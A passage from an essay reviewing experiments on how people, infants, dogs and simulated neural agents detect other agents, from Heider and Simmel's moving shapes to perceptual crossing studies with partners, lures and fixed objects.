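People attribute goals to moving things on very little evidence. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. They asked them only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly as people and in two cases as birds. All 33 wrote that the triangles fought, that the large one chased the other two shapes, and that it was shut in and tried to get out.

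Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 students, to interpret the shapes as people. All but one used words like "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, and half explained the fight as two men fighting over a woman. A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, a prisoner escapes his executioner, and in another, a man struggles with Evil and Fate. The third group's answers are weaker evidence that people see agents spontaneously, because Heider and Simmel asked them what kind of person each shape was. They do suggest that people who watch the same movements can agree that agents are present but disagree about what those agents want.

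Everything the viewers attributed to the shapes was false, since the shapes were cardboard cut-outs that someone moved a little between camera exposures. But Heider and Simmel had planned the movements as a sequence of fights, chases and escapes. As with the anglerfish's lure, an agent was responsible for the movement, but the viewers were wrong about where the agent was.

In more recent animations, the shapes have something closer to goals of their own. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) uses 500 videos of two trapezoids that differ in strength, have limited fields of view, and help, ignore or obstruct each other. Viewers had 23 labels for describing the interactions, and 18 of these were each chosen by most viewers of at least one video.

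### When movement looks like pursuit

Other experimenters have tried to find out which features of a movement make it look purposeful. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes two displays of a red circle and a green circle. The displays produce almost the same image on the retina, but the red circle seems to want to catch the green one in only one of them.

In *The Psychophysics of Chasing* (2009), Gao, Newman and Scholl varied how directly one disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep", among other discs that moved at random. People easily noticed a wolf that always headed almost straight for the sheep, but they often missed one that strayed further from the direct line, even though it was still closing in.

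People can also see pursuit where there is none. In *The Wolfpack Effect*, Gao, McCarthy and Scholl (2010) had people steer a disc among arrow-shaped darts that moved at random but always pointed at the disc. People felt that the darts were hunting them, and this impression affected how they steered. The darts did respond to the disc by turning towards it, but the paths they took weren't directed at catching anything.

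These displays show that human vision relies on a few cues that usually accompany pursuit, such as heading towards something and facing it. The cues work well for animals that have a front and move fairly directly towards their food. These experiments don't show how well the cues would work for an agent that moved sideways towards its goals or took several years to reach them.

### What infants expect of a goal-seeker

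Adults may see a chase in moving circles because they have seen so many chases and cartoons. Infants have seen far fewer, but they can't describe what they see, so researchers measure how long infants look at a scene. They repeat the scene until the infant loses interest, then show changed versions of it. If the infant looks longer at one version than at another, it presumably found that version more surprising.

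In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues repeatedly showed year-old infants a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the barrier. Sometimes the small circle jumped as before, and sometimes it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path.

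A second group of infants first saw the circle make the same jump, but with the barrier placed where it blocked nothing. When the barrier was gone, these infants did not look longer at the jump. This makes it unlikely that jumping over empty space is simply more interesting to watch. The first group seems to have expected the circle to take the most efficient route the obstacles allowed, while the second group had never seen it behave efficiently and had no such expectation.

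In a 1999 follow-up, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues found the same pattern in nine-month-olds but not in six-month-olds. The pattern persisted when they removed signs of life such as visible self-propulsion. Efficiency therefore seems to be enough for infants to treat something as having a goal, even if it doesn't look alive.

Infants thus appear to assume that an agent usually takes a good route to its goal, and Orseau and colleagues' test is based on a similar assumption. This can mislead infants when they don't know all of an agent's goals. The cleaning robot's detour through the sunlight might look as pointless to them as the circle's jump when there was no obstacle.

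### A faceless object that answers

Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose Gaze Will Infants Follow?*, let one-year-old infants interact with a furry brown object about the size of a small beach ball. One version had a face and another didn't. For some infants, the object beeped and flashed a light whenever the infant moved or made a sound. For others, it beeped and flashed just as much, but not in response to the infant. The object then turned towards one side of the room, and the researchers recorded whether the infant looked the same way.

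| | Beeped and flashed in response to the infant | Beeped and flashed regardless of the infant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had a face | Infants followed its turn | Infants followed its turn |
| Had no face | Infants followed its turn | Infants did not follow its turn |

The faceless object turned in the same way in both conditions, but infants followed its turn only if it had responded to them, so its movement alone doesn't explain why they looked to that side. They seem to have treated an object without eyes as something that could attend to the room, based on a short exchange of noises and flashes.

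The object was not attending to anything, since a hidden experimenter controlled it. In later experiments, Deligianni, Senju and colleagues (2011) replaced the experimenter with an eye tracker that made objects on a screen react automatically when an infant looked at them. Eight-month-olds then tended to look where the objects turned. This rules out subtle cues from an experimenter, but it also means that the infants were responding socially to a simple program. Responsiveness is good evidence of an agent only where few things other than agents respond, which is probably true of most infants' surroundings.

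### Live and replayed mothers

In the 1980s Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen tested how infants of about two months react when their mothers stop responding to them. Mother and infant first saw and heard each other over a live video link. The researchers then played the infant a recording of the mother from a few minutes earlier, so her face, voice and expressions were the same but she no longer reacted to what the infant was doing. Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2007) recount in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?* that the infants stopped coordinating with her and became distressed and withdrawn.

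Murray and Trevarthen tested very few infants, and the replay came after the live session, when an infant might have been getting tired. Rochat, Neisser and Marian (1998) tried to repeat the result with two-month-olds and found no reliable difference in how they responded to the live and replayed mothers. Nadel, Carchon and colleagues (1999) improved the design by switching from live to replay and back to live without a break. Their infants, about nine weeks old, paid less attention to the mother during the replay and more when she was live again, which tiredness can't explain.

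The failed replication makes it uncertain how reliably infants this young notice that a mother isn't responding. Even the positive results have two possible explanations. Infants may have a mechanism that compares what they do with what happens next, as György Gergely and John Watson proposed. Or they may be upset that the exchange has broken down, without having detected why. A live mother keeps the exchange going by adjusting when her baby looks away or smiles late, which a recording can't do.

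These explanations are hard to separate in studies of real mothers and babies, because faces and voices carry so many signals at once. IRCN Babylab's *Visual perceptual crossing* project plans to represent eye contact in a virtual space to test whether responsiveness alone attracts babies. The idea comes from an experiment with adults that removed faces, voices and nearly everything else.

### Two people on a line

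In *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) asked whether people could recognise one another when all they could sense was whether they were touching something. Lenay and Stewart (2012) describe the experiment in detail in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*. Ten pairs took part, blindfolded and in separate rooms. Each person used a mouse to move along a 600-pixel line whose ends were joined to make a loop. Whenever their position overlapped with an object, small pins pressed against a finger of their other hand.

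Each participant could meet three objects, all four pixels wide:

- **The partner.** When the two participants' positions overlapped, both felt it.
- **A fixed object.** Only one of the two participants could feel it.
- **A lure.** It copied all of the partner's movements from 50 pixels away. When a participant touched it, the partner felt nothing.

*Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares meeting the partner to making eye contact, and meeting the lure to looking at someone who is looking elsewhere. Participants had to click whenever they thought they had met the other person. They knew that the lure was a moving object, but not that it copied their partner's movements.

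| What the participant touched | Share of contacts | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to contacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Lure | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

Two thirds of the clicks were for the partner, but people were no more likely to click after touching the partner than after touching the lure. The last column gives each object's share of clicks divided by its share of contacts. People were about four times as likely to click after touching a moving object as after touching the fixed one. If they had touched all three objects equally often and responded to each as they did, about 49% of their clicks would have been for the lure and 41% for the partner.

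### How the partners found each other

The partner received more clicks because people touched it more than three times as often as the lure. This happened because nearly everyone who explores by touch develops a habit of reversing when they feel something and going back over it.

Suppose Alice crosses Bob. Both feel the contact and turn back, so they soon cross again, and this can go on for a long time. If Alice crosses Bob's lure instead, she turns back but Bob doesn't, because he felt nothing. He carries on searching, and the lure moves away with him. Two people who are both looking for someone, and who both turn back to whatever they touch, therefore end up together without either having to work out which object is which.

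The same habit explains some of the mistakes. Suppose Bob has found his own fixed object and is moving back and forth over it to make sure. His lure, 50 pixels away, moves back and forth too. If Alice is there, she feels something that keeps returning and never stays in one place, and she clicks. Lenay and Stewart found that people were most likely to click after many contacts within two seconds with something whose position they couldn't pin down. This is a sensible rule because another person usually stays close without staying still, but it fails when a lure does the same.

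Lenay and Stewart then tested whether individuals could learn to use the interaction to identify their partner. In a second experiment, with 20 people, the partner, the moving object and the fixed object each had a different sound: a car horn, a lorry horn or a bicycle bell. After exploring for two minutes, participants had to match each sound to its source. They identified all three correctly in 60 of 80 attempts. By the last session they recognised the partner's sound 85% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who knew which object was fixed and guessed between the other two. It made no clear difference whether the moving object copied the partner live or replayed the partner's movements from an earlier session.

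However, the sounds made the task easier in a way that has little to do with recognising a person. A participant could make a good individual judgement by noticing which of the two moving sounds occurred more often, but this would depend on a label that real agents don't carry.

### Where the recognition takes place

Researchers disagree about where recognition happens in these experiments. Some conclude that it can take place in the interaction itself, which separates partners from lures. Others conclude that interaction gives each individual better evidence, but that recognition still happens inside individuals. People could similarly disagree about whether the paper someone uses to multiply large numbers is part of their calculating or only helps them calculate.

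Di Paolo and colleagues support the first reading with simulated agents that have a touch sensor, a few artificial neurons and two motors. They started with random connections between the neurons. Over many generations, they kept the agents that stayed closest to their partners and made slightly altered copies of them. The successful agents had no part designed to detect responsiveness, yet they soon evolved to avoid the lure, which had seemed the hard part. Avoiding the fixed object took longer to evolve.

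Two agents that keep reversing over each other meet at about the same place every time, so each senses the other much as it would a fixed object. The evolved agents distinguished partners from fixed objects by how long each contact lasted. When two agents cross in opposite directions at the same speed, the contact lasts half as long as when one of them crosses a stationary object, so a partner seems smaller than a fixed object of the same size. When Di Paolo and colleagues made the fixed object smaller, the agents mistook it for a partner.

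Their other simulation resembled the experiment with recordings of mothers. One agent met either a live partner or a recording of that partner's movements. Small sensing errors made the agent drift a little. A live partner followed it and restored contact, but the recording didn't, and the agent soon wandered off. It behaved as though it had noticed the difference, although nothing inside it compared its actions with the partner's responses.

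This shows that such a comparison isn't necessary for treating live and recorded partners differently, though babies may still make one. Di Paolo and colleagues also selected agents for leaving the recording, so a preference for live partners was built into the simulation. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) addresses this by looking for general drives that could lead agents to prefer interacting with each other even if nobody tells them when they are doing so.

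The evidence from people was also open to a simpler explanation. In *Interaction and social cognition*, Michael and Overgaard (2012) argue that interaction in the original experiment only made it easier for each person to judge individually. They argued more broadly against the "interactive turn" in psychology in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research* (2015). Critics also pointed out that people who clicked at random times would have got much the same result, since they would usually have been touching their partners.

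The figures support this for the most important distinction, between the partner and the lure. Random clicks would have picked the partner over the lure 78% of the time, because 78% of contacts with moving objects were with the partner. The participants picked the partner over the lure only 74% of the time, so their judgement helped them only to reject the fixed object.

### Working as a team

In *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) suspected that people had failed to tell their partner from a lure because nobody had asked them to cooperate. They told each of 17 pairs that they were a team and should help each other find one another. Each pair played 15 one-minute rounds, and each player could click once per round. A correct click earned the team a point, a wrong one lost it a point, and players didn't learn their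 scores during the experiment.

| What the player touched | Contacts | Clicks | Chance of a click after each contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner | 28,996 | 338 | 1.17% |
| Lure | 5,046 | 33 | 0.65% |
| Fixed object | 5,621 | 11 | 0.20% |

This time, players were nearly twice as likely to click after touching the partner as after touching the lure. Random clicks would have picked the partner over the lure 85% of the time, compared with 91% for the players' actual clicks. Most of their success therefore still came from touching the partner more often than the lure, but they had also begun to tell the two apart.

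Froese and colleagues think the players in each pair recognised each other, rather than only one recognising the other. Both players clicked correctly in 131 rounds and only one did in 76. Each player was correct in about two thirds of the rounds, so if their successes had been independent, we would expect both to be correct in about 112 rounds and only one in about 114. The players therefore tended to succeed in the same rounds. When both were right, they often clicked within two seconds of each other, although neither could sense the other's click. Differences in skill between pairs could explain some of the shared success, but not the timing.

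Players also rated how clearly they had experienced their partner's presence, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (a clear experience). Ratings averaged 3.11 when both players clicked correctly, 2.75 when only one did, and 2.89 for wrong clicks. So players who clicked correctly when their partner did not felt the partner's presence no more clearly than players who clicked on a lure or a fixed object. *The Feeling Is Mutual* (2020) also reports that clear experiences went with mutual recognition rather than one-sided recognition.

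This is the best evidence that the experience depends on both people, but an individual could still be inferring it from what they felt. Players had taken turns more, alternately moving over each other and holding still, before the clicks on which both were right. Froese and colleagues scored turn-taking from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.23 when both players were right and 0.14 when only one was. Players who were both right had therefore felt a different pattern of touches, which could explain why their experience was clearer.

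We can make the individual reading more precise. Suppose that when Alice turns back after a contact, she touches the same thing again within a second 80% of the time if it is her partner and 30% of the time if it is the lure. If she started out thinking that the two were equally likely, three renewed contacts in a row would make the partner about 19 times as likely as the lure:

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^3 \approx 19$$

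Alice could make this inference without knowing anything about her partner's mind. But the 80% depends on both of them turning back, so the interaction produces the evidence, which Alice may then use. I think this combination fits the human results better than either reading alone. People hardly used the available evidence in the 2009 experiment, and used it a little in the 2014 experiment.

Where we say the recognition takes place matters less for recognising an unfamiliar agent. On either reading, someone who only watched Bob and his lure would see two identical movements, and would have to act on them to discover that one reacts.

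### Later versions of the experiment

Later studies examined how awareness of the other person develops. In *Using minimal human-computer interfaces for studying the interactive development of social awareness*, Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) reanalysed their experiment round by round and found that the partner's presence tended to become clearer to players, even though they never learned whether they had clicked correctly. *A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception* (2017) reported that people tended to become aware of the other person while that person was exploring them, and then began to explore in return. This may mean that receiving someone else's attention is a stronger cue to their presence than anything one finds by searching.

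*Joint Perception of a Shared Object* (2016) changed the task so that 24 participants had to work out which objects both they and their partner could feel. Success correlated with how well the partners coordinated their movements. The task is a very simple version of Davidson's triangulation, but it doesn't test his claim that thought depends on triangulation, because all the participants could already think.

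*An open-source perceptual crossing device for investigating brain dynamics during human interaction* (2024) describes equipment for running the experiment while recording both participants' brain activity, and cites evidence that this activity differs between live interaction and merely watching. Such recordings could show when recognition begins. But a difference between live and replayed partners wouldn't settle whether individuals infer an agent from its responses or the interaction itself produces the recognition, because both accounts predict that difference.

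### Partners who are less alike

In all these versions of perceptual crossing with people, both partners were human. They had similar hands, reaction times and habits of exploring, and both understood the language of the instructions. The experiments show that people can detect an agent through a very limited signal. They don't show that agents with different concepts could recognise one another, because limiting the signal hid the participants' concepts but didn't make them different.

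*Sensitivity to Social Contingency in Adults with High-Functioning Autism* (2018) tested whether autistic adults would find it harder to detect by touch that someone was responding to them. They did as well as the other participants. The task may therefore need little ordinary social skill. People who differ in how easily they read faces and conversation may be equally good at it, though they still have far more in common than two species would.

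Simulations can make partners differ much more. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*, Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo paired simulated agents that had evolved separately and had different connections between their neurons. Earlier researchers had nearly always paired agents with exact copies of themselves. On a scale where 0.5 means that two agents find each other no better than chance and 1 means that they always do, pairs of three-neuron agents averaged 0.78 and pairs of four-neuron agents averaged 0.84. Most pairs either did very well or failed, and the similarity of their connections only weakly predicted which.

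An agent that had evolved to find copies of itself could therefore find many strangers, but not all, and it could also be fooled. Merritt and colleagues gave one agent a decoy that moved back and forth at a fixed rate and could sense nothing. At many combinations of speed and distance, the agent stayed with the decoy as if it were a partner. It didn't stay when the decoy copied the rhythm of the agent's usual interactions, so the agent wasn't simply looking for something that moved like itself.

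In *The Effect of Timescale Dependence on Dyadic Interactions* (2025), Severino, Winkler and Barwich kept one agent at its normal speed and ran its partner, including the partner's neurons, up to 1,000 times more slowly or 50 times faster. Both agents were capable of recognising a partner at their own speed, and pairs typically coped with a difference of up to about ten times. Beyond that, the faster agent treated the slower one as a fixed object, because the slower agent's responses came too late to matter. The slower agent treated the faster one like a lure, because the faster agent had moved on before the slower one could react.

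The tenfold limit applies to these small circuits and needn't apply to an agent that can remember and deliberately slow down. Severino, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Social contingency in embodied neural networks relies on co-constructed dynamical mechanisms*, suggest a more general requirement. They analysed 111 successful circuits, which used four different strategies and switched between them depending on their past and their partner's strategy. In all of them, what the agent sensed followed a pattern over time that occurred with partners but not with objects, and an interaction remained stable only while that pattern was present. Agents could both rely on such a pattern without sharing any concepts, but these agents had all evolved only to find each other.

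In *A Minimal Turing Test*, 70 students moved along a line, heard a sound when they met another agent, and had to judge whether it was a human or a program. *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026) compares characters controlled by a program, by a person, or by each in turn. People rated the character always controlled by a program lowest for agency and likeability, and the one always controlled by a person highest. In the two cases where control switched, people's social responses depended on how much of the interaction a person had controlled, and when.

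In that study, "agency" means that a human is in control. Both experiments test whether people can tell humans from programs, not whether they can tell agents from non-agents. A participant who correctly answered "program" might still have been dealing with a system that pursued goals.

Gergely, Petró and colleagues (2013), in *What Are You or Who Are You?*, tested how dogs recognise agents by introducing them to a remote-controlled toy car in a room with food that the dogs couldn't reach. For some dogs, the car moved mechanically along fixed routes, while for others it responded to what the dog did and took varied routes towards the food. The dogs looked longer at the responsive car and looked back and forth more between it and the food, as dogs often do when they want a person's help.

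A toy car has no face, smell or voice that would mark it as an animal, so the dogs seem to have relied on what it did. In a way they were right to treat it as an agent, because an experimenter was steering it. But these pets had long experience of humans fetching things for them, and they may have treated the car as an odd sort of human. A wild animal without that experience would be a better test, especially if its partner wanted something the animal had no use for.
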